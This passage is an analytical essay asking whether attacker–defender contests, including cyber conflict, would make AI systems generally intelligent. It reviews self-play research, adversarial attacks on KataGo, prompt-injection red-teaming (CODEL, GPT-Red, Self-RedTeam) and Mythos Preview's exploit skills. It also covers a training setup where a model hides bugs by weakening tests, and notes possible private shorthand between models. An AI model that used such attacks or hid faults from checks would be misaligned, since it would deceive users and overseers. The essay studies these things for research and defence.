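Humans are the one species with something like general intelligence, and they have fought each other throughout their history. Conflict among people might therefore be a better precedent than conflict with predators. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tested this idea with a mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain allows her to learn more skills, which she uses to get energy in four kinds of challenge:

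- working alone against nature, for example to find food
- working with a partner against nature
- competing against another individual
- joining a partner to compete against another pair.

The researchers set the proportion of each type of challenge, let the pattern of growth evolve, and compared the resulting adults with real ones. The closest match to modern humans came from a mix of 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups, and about 0% competition between individuals. The predicted adult brain weighed about 1.28 kilograms, against an observed 1.31.

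The percentages describe how often each challenge occurs, so they don't mean that conflict accounts for 10% of the human brain's size. In the best-fitting version, cooperation and competition between groups both make brains smaller, probably because each member of a pair can rely on the other's skills. Competition between individuals makes brains larger under some assumptions, but the resulting bodies are smaller than real human bodies.

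McElreath explains that competition has so little effect in the model because when one competitor gains skill, the others may gain it too, which reduces the energy that the extra skill brings in. A nut, by contrast, doesn't become harder to crack when someone learns to crack it. When competition between groups and cooperation were both fairly common, the model sometimes produced an arms race in brain size, but the race led to cycling or collapse. Food became so hard to win from large-brained rivals that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and females reproduced early instead. Similarly, the attacker in the $1,000 example gives up when every available method costs more than a breach is worth.

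Later work has changed the interpretation of the model but not the role of conflict in it. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow brain size over evolutionary time. Brains grew without direct selection for larger ones, because brain size was genetically correlated with a trait that affects fertility. The correlation arose when individuals faced a demanding environment and, apparently, when culture accumulated over generations. If that is correct, a population could become more intelligent as a by-product of selection for something else. This slightly supports the claim about general AI, because a contest wouldn't have to reward generality directly. But in this model the by-product came from a difficult environment rather than from fighting.

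All of these results depend heavily on the model. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) keep the 60/30/10 mix but describe it as fitted values, and they know of few data that could test it independently. Some of the model's histories are clearly unrealistic. The predicted brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. McElreath adds that the model leaves out cultural dynamics and has no clear significance for other species. The model also covers only competition within a species, so it doesn't test predator–prey races like the one Jerison proposed.

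Comparisons among living primates offer a partial check. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found a clear positive association between brain size and the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, was generally a weaker predictor, though it did about as well for the size of one region involved in planning and self-control. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles warn that such correlations can't show the cause, since animals with larger brains may be better able to live in large groups or difficult places.

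Much of what a hacking agent faces would count as "nature" in these models. An old billing system, for example, is complicated, but it doesn't change because someone has learned to break into it. If the comparison holds at all, agents would gain more broad skill from the variety of software than from the opponents defending it. Developers can provide that variety without conflict by having agents repair programs or answer questions about them.

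### Pathogens and immune systems

Pathogens and immune systems are probably a closer match to cyber conflict than wolves and deer are. Their contest involves intrusion, detection, disguise and copying, and it has gone on for far longer than brains have existed. The adaptive immune system of vertebrates, which learns to recognise particular invaders, is roughly 500 million years old.

Immune cells shuffle segments of their genes to produce a huge variety of antibodies, molecules that stick to specific targets. During an infection, the body copies the cells whose antibodies stick best, with frequent mutations, and keeps the improved versions. This process can even produce antibodies against synthetic chemicals that no ancestor encountered. It shows great robustness within the contest, as premise 3 uses the term, but it has never led an immune system to do anything like planning a journey.

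Pathogens have evolved equally elaborate defences without developing a brain. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness carries genes for many hundreds of surface coats and switches between them faster than the immune system can adapt to each one. Other pathogens have become simpler. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that lives in the human body, has only about 500 genes, against more than 4,000 in *E. coli*, because its host supplies many of the substances that other bacteria have to make. A computer worm that relies on stolen software and someone else's language model could lose abilities for the same reason.

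The contest between immune systems and pathogens is good evidence that a long and inventive arms race doesn't have to produce general intelligence. It's weaker evidence about AI agents, because the machinery that makes antibodies can't be used for much else. A language model uses the same parameters to write an exploit and to summarise a contract, so training it on one could improve it at the other.

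## What self-play teaches a system beyond the contest

Training a language model to write exploits could make it worse at summarising contracts, because each change to its parameters can disrupt abilities it already has. Researchers therefore need to measure whether skill gained in a contest transfers to other tasks. They have done so, mostly using self-play, in games, in programming and in a few contests between attacking and defending language models.

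### Opponents that keep pace

A learner needs opponents that it can beat some of the time. Suppose a chess program plays 128 games between updates to its parameters. If it is a beginner and its opponent is a grandmaster, it loses all 128, and the results don't distinguish its better moves from its worse ones. If the opponent is hopeless, the program wins all 128 and has the same problem. The variance of a single result is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for evenly matched players, but only about 0.01 for a player who wins 1% of the time.

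A copy of the learner is an evenly matched opponent from the start and stays one as the learner improves. The developer doesn't have to find better and better teachers, and the games supply as much training data as the developer can pay to generate.

The best-known success is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and overtook a leading program in each within about a day of self-play. The same training method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each, and each network could play only its own game.

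### Contests in richer worlds

A contest in a more varied world than that of chess might teach a system more. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when the seekers could not see them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Neither side earned a reward for touching the objects.

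Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls using ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps in place before hiding. The seekers found they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders began locking the boxes too. This is one of the clearest arms races between learning agents, and each step looked cleverer than the one before.

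Baker and colleagues then trained the agents further on five new tasks, such as remembering where objects had gone, locking boxes in a particular order, and moving boxes to marked positions. They compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had only practised exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents on the counting task, and on building a shelter they took slightly longer to reach the same score as the agents with no earlier training. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to reuse easily. This is a weak result for transfer, since the new tasks used the same kind of world and the same kinds of object.

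XLand, a DeepMind project from 2021, trained agents on a much wider variety of games. Each agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated worlds. Some games were competitive, some were cooperative, and in others the agent played alone. An automatic process kept choosing tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. The trained agents could score at least some points on nearly every new computer-generated task that a person could do, and they made some progress at games the researchers had held back from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent had no ready solution, it often tried different actions until something worked.

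These agents were general compared with AlphaZero, but only within XLand, where every task involved moving around and arranging simple objects. The result also doesn't show that competition made them general. People had designed an enormous range of tasks, and the agents might have learned much the same habits from those tasks without any opponents.

### Strong programs with large gaps

Self-play can leave a system with exploitable weaknesses even in the game it trained on. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play, plays far better than any human. In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

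An opposing program beat the Go program KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo detected the danger too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and used it to beat leading programs without a computer's help. Millions of games of self-play had apparently left this gap because nothing in training led a copy of KataGo to play so strangely.

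The weakness was difficult to repair. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair, as well as repeated training against newly trained attackers and a different neural network design. Some of the repairs stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers trained specifically to beat the repaired program, and most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the old one. Since gaps persisted even in Go, which has simple rules and a fixed board, a network defender that improves through self-play will probably have them too, and a fairly limited attacker could win by finding one.

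Beating one's latest opponent may also not amount to general strength because games can contain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2020 that most real games contain many cycles, partly because players can recognise each other from their early moves. Suppose that three chess programs each have a distinctive opening, and that B resigns when it sees A's opening, C when it sees B's, and A when it sees C's. These programs form a cycle, and far longer ones are possible if the players have time to exchange more moves. Nobody writes chess programs like that, but mediocre players do have different weaknesses, and each can lose to a style that others handle easily. The researchers found most cycling at middling levels of skill and little among the best and worst players. Training against varied opponents can help a learner get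 past the middling levels, which is also why the Core War experiments kept their old champions. In cyber conflict, where the software keeps changing, even good players may never get far beyond those levels.

### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

A language model starts with much knowledge that AlphaZero lacked, so a contest might teach it something it can use elsewhere. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging test of this. The researchers had language models play three small games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (three cards and one round of betting) and a simple negotiation over resources. Each model wrote out its reasoning before every move, and the researchers updated its parameters after each batch of games.

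The method needed a correction for unequal roles. In tic-tac-toe the first player has an advantage, so a win by the first player says less about the quality of its moves. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average *b* of the reward for each role in each game and trains on the difference,

*A* = *R* − *b*,

where *R* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts for 0.6 when moving first and 1.4 when moving second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and in one run their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. So a contest can damage ability outside the game quite badly if the training is set up poorly.

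The researchers then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions and one set covering many academic subjects. None of these appeared in training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The table gives the average percentage score over the eight tests.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
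|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Playing tic-tac-toe and three-card poker improved mathematics and science scores by ten points, which is surprising and real evidence of transfer. Competition against an improving opponent also seems to have mattered. When a model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than in self-play, where its win rate against a recent version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random.

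Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits of reasoning that are useful in both games and mathematics. They had another language model look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through the possible cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because most mathematics problems don't involve chance.

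However, the gain depended heavily on the starting model. The first three models in the table are base models, trained on text but not yet taught to follow instructions or work through problems reliably. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already had training of that kind and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The simplest explanation is that the games mostly brought out abilities the base models already had, and that ordinary later training brings out many of the same ones.

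The game results support the same conclusion. The researchers tested the model trained on all three games against a stronger version of Gemini, both in those games and in three unfamiliar ones. It won 59.5% of its games on average, compared with 18.7% for the base model and 57.6% for an ordinary instruction-trained model. Self-play therefore raised the base model's win rate to only about two points above that of the instruction-trained model.

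The experiment was also small, using about 51,000 games and taking roughly a day on eight chips. Much larger contests might do more, but the gains had already begun to level off, and the games were simple enough that a model would soon run out of things to learn.

### One model that breaks software and repairs it

Software is a more promising setting than tic-tac-toe because real programs contain so much more to learn. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes training a single model to play two roles. In the first, the model received a working software project, worked out how to run its tests, damaged the code so that some tests failed, and removed or weakened those tests to hide the damage. In the second, it repaired the code, using the missing tests as a description of what the program should do. A failed repair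 could become a new, more complicated bug for the model to fix.

The bug-setter's reward depended on *s*, the fraction of repair attempts that succeeded. It was

- −1 if the bug failed basic checks, for example because it broke no tests
- −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeded or every one failed
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

With eight attempts per bug, the reward was 0.775 for a bug that the model repaired once and 0.1 for one that it repaired four times. Harder bugs therefore brought higher rewards, but the model would often fail all eight attempts at an extremely hard bug, which incurred the penalty. The average reward was highest when the model's success rate was roughly 20–25%. As the model got better at repairs, the bugs had to become harder to keep its success rate in that range.

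Self-play training began with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had not yet gone through its own reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluation noise on the first test was about 2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain. The model also stayed ahead of a copy trained on the same software projects with problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English, which the self-play training never used, so the skill carried over to a somewhat different form of the task.

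This is good evidence of transfer to a related task, but both the training and the tests consisted of repairing software. Rivalry also seems to have mattered less than the word "self-play" suggests. Wei and colleagues tried a version that rewarded the bug-setter for any valid bug, however easy or hard to repair, and it did almost as well. The way the model made bugs mattered more. With no detailed guidance, it mostly produced trivial one-line changes and learned least. It did best when it deleted substantial parts of a program or brought back faults from the project's history.

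A copy of the model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier runs fell behind, and one that only inserted bugs got worse at repairs. The model seems to have benefited from constantly creating and solving new problems in real code, but little from the competition between the two roles.

Wei and colleagues also explain why further self-play might stop improving the system. In chess, both players are bound by the same rules, and long self-play can be expected to explore what those rules allow. A bug-setter chooses the problem, so it can earn a high reward while teaching the solver nothing. It could make a program fail at random and hide the cause so well that no solver could find it. Or it could settle on one kind of difficulty and keep adjusting it. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, for example, the setter can always add another digit, and the solver would learn nothing about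 other problems.

They propose limiting the self-play and keeping it tied to a large variety of real code. They also warn that a model could lose its natural language if it communicated only with itself for long enough, since a private shorthand may work better within the game. Under blind selection, there would be no developer to limit the self-play or tie it to real code. Attacking programs that can choose where they fight might likewise keep refining one successful trick forever.

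Any closed contest also limits what a system can learn. In an example from the same paper, someone with only a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but very little about what real software projects contain. Similarly, two agents fighting over a simulated network can discover only what the simulation and their prior knowledge make available. Real networks contain far more, but an agent doesn't need an opponent to learn from them.

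### Training language models to attack and defend

The most direct test of premise 3 would be to train a model in attack and defence and then measure its performance on tasks unrelated to security. The closest evidence comes from contests where one model uses language to try to get another to misbehave.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single model write requests as an attacker and respond to them as a defender. The attacker won if the defender gave a harmful response to a disguised harmful request, or refused a harmless request that looked suspicious. The method, called Self-RedTeam, made models much harder to trick on safety tests they had not trained on. The attacks also stayed more varied than when an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

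The researchers tested the same models, including the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|
| Before the safety training | 36.9 |
| Defence only, against fixed attacks | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 21.0 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 37.7 |
| Self-play with ordinary examples mixed in | 38.1 |

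The model became much better at resisting attacks but much worse as an assistant. Competition probably didn't cause the decline, since training only on fixed attacks did nearly as much damage, and self-play did none when the model answered without first reasoning in private. Mixing in ordinary requests with good answers fixed the problem for this model, though it lost some of its resistance to attack. A Llama model still lost about three points with the ordinary examples. These results don't suggest that the contest itself taught the models to be better assistants.

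Agents that use tools face a related danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, first showed how narrow existing defences could be. They rewrote 48 known attacks to fit more naturally into the agent's work, without changing their intended effect. Success rates against three defences rose from 6–15% to 21–54%.

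The researchers then trained a defender in rounds. In each round, a search program looked for attacks that still worked against the current defender, and the defender trained on its failures. The overall attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. The defender also completed about 78% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack. The researchers based part of its reward on progress on the user's task and reserved a quarter of the training prompts for harmless work, so that it couldn't succeed by refusing every task.

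### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger contest of this kind at OpenAI. GPT-Red is a model that looks for weaknesses in other models, mainly vulnerability to prompt injection, so that OpenAI can fix them. It trained against a varied group of defending models that were also learning. In each exercise, GPT-Red could edit only a small part of what the defender would read, and could test several versions on the defender before submitting a final attempt. GPT-Red earned a reward if that attempt worked and obeyed the rules, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing its original task.

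The variety of defenders was important. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods. With several, it had to work out each one's weaknesses. In a smaller self-play run, later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, a good sign that the contest mostly avoided cycling.

The run used about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues believe it is the largest documented safety training run. If scale alone could make a contest between attacker and defender produce general ability, one might expect to see it in this run.

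GPT-Red did become more robust within the contest. In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition that it hadn't trained on, it found working attacks in more cases than the human competitors or GPT-5.5 did. On ten other unfamiliar tasks, it was no better than GPT-5.5 at the easy ones, but kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. It also achieved all three goals the researchers set for attacking a real vending-machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office.

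OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a new exercise based on the same competition, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against that model. GPT-5.6 was less robust on some harder tests, but its robustness was above 50% even on kinds of attack and scenario that OpenAI had left out of its training. Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel" in which stronger defenders produce stronger attackers, and those attackers produce stronger defenders. That would be a sustained arms race in the sense of premise 1, though OpenAI's staff would run every round.

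Two details of GPT-Red's training limit what it can show about general AI. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the contest improved a general system that could already write, program and reason. The researchers also mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep the model good at following instructions, working interactively on code and being honest. They evidently thought that training on attacks alone might damage those abilities, and the results for Self-RedTeam suggest this worry was reasonable.

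Wallace and colleagues report gains in attacking and resisting attacks, and don't claim that the contest made GPT-Red better at anything else. Even if it had improved at, say, planning experiments, the ordinary tasks would have been an obvious alternative explanation.

### Unfamiliar networks

All of these language-model contests were about text. The evidence so far suggests that some agents that practise moving through computer networks learn something extremely narrow, although one might expect such practice to teach something broader. Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained attackers on a simulated company network with 11 computers. The network had six versions, which differed only in the numerical addresses of the computers and subnetworks. The agents trained on five and then had to attack the sixth.

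Agents that had tied their decisions to particular addresses did much worse when the network's addresses changed, even though the same plan of attack would still have worked. Agents that described computers by their role or condition, rather than by address, did considerably better. So did agents that the researchers briefly retrained on the changed network, though they recovered only part of the loss.

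The most successful agents on the unfamiliar sixth network were language models that had not trained on the game. They owed their flexibility to training on large amounts of text, but they had problems such as repeating invalid actions, and they needed more computing power to run. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the different kinds of agent worked under different assumptions.

Agents trained in simulations don't have to be narrow. Lukáš and colleagues review earlier experiments in which agents met a new network in every training episode. Some of those agents could handle unfamiliar networks, but others, including strong defenders from a research competition, still lost much of their skill. Variety in training seems to help, as it did in XLand. The attackers in the renumbering experiment faced no active defender, so the result reflects practice in hacking rather than the effects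 of conflict. An opponent that changed the addresses would have forced agents to stop relying on them, but random shuffling by a developer would have done the same.

### How far the skill travelled

Researchers use "generalisation" to mean robustness within a contest, transfer to related tasks or general ability, so the three are easy to confuse. The table classifies each result by the broadest kind of improvement it is evidence for.

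| System | What improved | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents on the renumbered network | Attacks on familiar addresses | Often not even robust |
| AlphaZero and KataGo | Play in one game | Robustness, with a large gap in KataGo's case |
| Self-RedTeam, CoDeL and GPT-Red | Attacking or resisting unfamiliar opponents | Robustness |
| XLand | Unfamiliar games in the same simulated world | Robustness and some related tasks |
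| Hide-and-seek | Three of five tasks with similar objects | Weak transfer to related tasks |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Repairs from descriptions in English | Related tasks |
| SPIRAL | Mathematics and science questions | Less closely related tasks |

None of these results shows general ability. SPIRAL comes closest, because training on three-card poker improved scores in graduate-level science, which has no obvious connection to the game. But a gain of a few points on academic tests is far from being able to do most intellectual work, and the models that already reasoned well gained the least. To produce general AI, a contest would have to keep improving systems that are already good at many things.

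Cyber conflict might teach more general skills than poker does, since it involves programming, reading and sometimes persuasion. A fairly simple experiment could test this by training three copies of one capable model with the same amount of computing. The first would train only by attacking and defending networks against an improving opponent, the second would practise on equally varied networks with no opponent, and the third would train on ordinary programming and mathematics. Researchers would then test all three on unrelated work, such as contract law or planning a chemistry experiment.

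If the first copy gained four points on the unrelated work and the second gained one, rivalry would account for about three of the first copy's points. If both gained four, the variety of networks would be the more likely cause, and conflict would be unnecessary. If the third copy gained six, the contest would have taught something general but been a poor use of the computing. That result would satisfy premise 3 but count against premise 4.

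## Where the cyber skill of current AI systems came from

Cyber conflict could bring general AI closer through training only if systems first became skilled at attack and defence, and that skill then made them better at other things. AI companies now have general-purpose models that are also very good at hacking, so the history of these models is a partial test of premise 4.

### Three possible explanations

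On the general-first account, a model hacks well because it is good at programming and reasoning, much as a good mechanic can usually work out how to start a car without the key. On the cyber-first account, practice in attack and defence makes a model better at unrelated work. On the common-cause account, developers apply more computing power and better training methods to many kinds of task, including security, and the model improves at each, but neither cyber skill nor general ability produces the other.

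These accounts predict different results if a developer changes only the security tasks in a model's training.

| Account | Security tasks removed | Many more security tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| General-first | Hacking stays nearly as good | Little change in hacking or other work |
| Cyber-first | Hacking and unrelated work both get worse | Unrelated work improves |
| Common-cause | Only hacking gets worse | Only hacking improves |

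The explanation could be a mixture, but only the cyber-first part would support premise 4. No developer seems to have published this experiment for a leading model, so the available evidence is indirect.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best evidence for the general-first account concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. In one test, the models tried to turn flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

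In another test, the researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused from tier 1 to tier 5, where tier 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

The Firefox figures exaggerate how varied Mythos Preview's exploits were. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a formal version of the test, in which almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which normally limits the damage from an exploit. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could use four flaws to run its own code, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

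One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which numbered bytes have arrived. OpenBSD didn't check the start of the reported range, so an attacker could give a number about 2³¹ away from the real ones. OpenBSD compares these numbers by subtracting them in 32-bit arithmetic, which overflows at that distance, so the attacker's number counted as both lower than one value and higher than a larger one. This made OpenBSD run code that should have been unreachable, and the machine crashed.

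Finding or repairing this flaw takes careful reading of code and an understanding of computer arithmetic. This fits Anthropic's explanation of the jump. The company says it did not explicitly train the model for these capabilities. Carlini and colleagues write that the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model much better at patching flaws.

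If that is right, general ability came first in this case. But the account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't inspect the training. Anthropic also has some reason to prefer this account, since a company looks more responsible if its model picked up hacking by accident. The word "explicitly" also allows for a good deal of security material in the training. Internet text includes descriptions of exploits and solutions to hacking contests, and ordinary programming tasks can include fixing security flaws.

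*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, overstates Anthropic's statement by saying the company didn't train the model on security-related tasks. The system card doesn't show whether this is true. It lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, but doesn't mention any kind of task, security-related or otherwise.

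### How large the jump was

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

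Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. They reached about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations searching their own software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

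So the jump was real, at least for exploits. Identifying its cause also requires knowing whether the model's other abilities jumped at the same time. If only its hacking ability had risen above trend, narrow security training would be the obvious explanation.

Other abilities improved sharply too. Anthropic tracks them with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the score rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the two periods. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about these scores, argues that the gain in general capability was more worrying than the hacking. If its title is right, the model was roughly six months ahead of trend in general capability. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for security,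 though the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different tests and trends.

A broad jump in ability fits the general-first and common-cause accounts. It would also fit the cyber-first account if security training had caused the whole jump. But after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. The company kept the details secret, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

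### Growth rates

Another approach is to compare how fast the two kinds of ability have grown. AISI and METR both measure a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives estimates for 80% reliability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar study that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did with ten security professionals. The last column of the table converts each doubling time *d*, in months, into a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/*d*).

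| Tasks | Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber | AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software | AISI's calculation from METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Up to early 2026, cyber horizons seem to have grown at about the same rate as software horizons, or slightly more slowly. The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months isn't meaningful, because leaving out a single model could move AISI's figure to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

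Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, while adding Mythos Preview to METR's results only shortened the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. Both sets of tests had become too easy to measure how far ahead the model was, so this difference may not mean that cyber skill is pulling ahead of software skill. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. METR found that the model could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

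Even accurate trends couldn't show which ability caused the other. The tests overlap, since hacking involves a lot of programming and METR's suite includes some security tasks. Companies also change a model's data, size and training methods together between releases, so a new version rarely improves in only one ability. If one ability led to the other within a single training run, outsiders would first see both when the model was released.

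Using a broader index doesn't fully remove the overlap with hacking tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and work by agents, while progress in mathematics drives more of the change at the top of Epoch AI's index. If he is right, a model that got much better at handling large programs would rise on both Anthropic's index and a hacking test for the same reason.

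Growth in reinforcement learning is also a plausible common cause of improvements in programming, mathematics and security. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, links the recent pace of progress to this growth, which it expects to slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold by spending 9% more in total, but if it already uses half the budget, the same increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. A company that used the extra training for all three skills could see them improve quickly without any of them causing the others.

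Faster growth in cyber skill would be ambiguous too, because it could come from companies starting to train for it or from steady general progress, which can also produce a sudden jump in hacking. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step, it will succeed in about 36%. An improvement that would look modest on most tests makes the whole exploit about 31 times as likely to work. This effect might partly explain the jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181.

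### What companies disclose about security training

Anthropic's statement covers only one model, so it can't be extended to others such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does train some models in attack and defence, such as GPT-Red. Epoch AI's benchmark data also include a model called GPT-5.5-cyber, but it is unclear from the name alone whether OpenAI gave it extra security training or made it less likely to refuse security work.

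The evidence from Anthropic's later models is also unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of the same model, of which Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain work in fields such as cybersecurity. The card's summary presents the model as an advance in coding, office work and problem-solving, including mathematics and science. This suggests that strong hacking ability still comes with a general model and Anthropic then has to restrict it, but Anthropic would need the same safeguards if it had trained the model to hack.

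AI companies will probably train models more on security tasks, if they don't already, because these tasks suit reinforcement learning well. Many security flaws cause memory errors that existing tools detect automatically. Carlini and colleagues used such a tool to check Opus 4.6's findings, and they report that all 112 flaws they sent to Firefox's developers were real. A program can therefore reward a model for finding flaws without anyone reading its work.

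If OpenAI did train Astra intensively to hack, the general-first account explains less of Astra's skill and the common-cause account explains more. The cyber-first account would gain little support unless that training also improved other skills, such as legal writing. There is no strong reason to assume it did, because the self-play experiments produced mostly narrow gains.

Security training also doesn't have to involve conflict. When a model searches a fixed copy of OpenBSD for flaws, no opponent is changing the code to keep it out.

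### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, which is a strong alternative to conflict as a way of speeding up AI development. They write code for new training methods, run experiments and analyse the results. If this work produces a better model, that model can help develop the next one. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI develops its successors without people.

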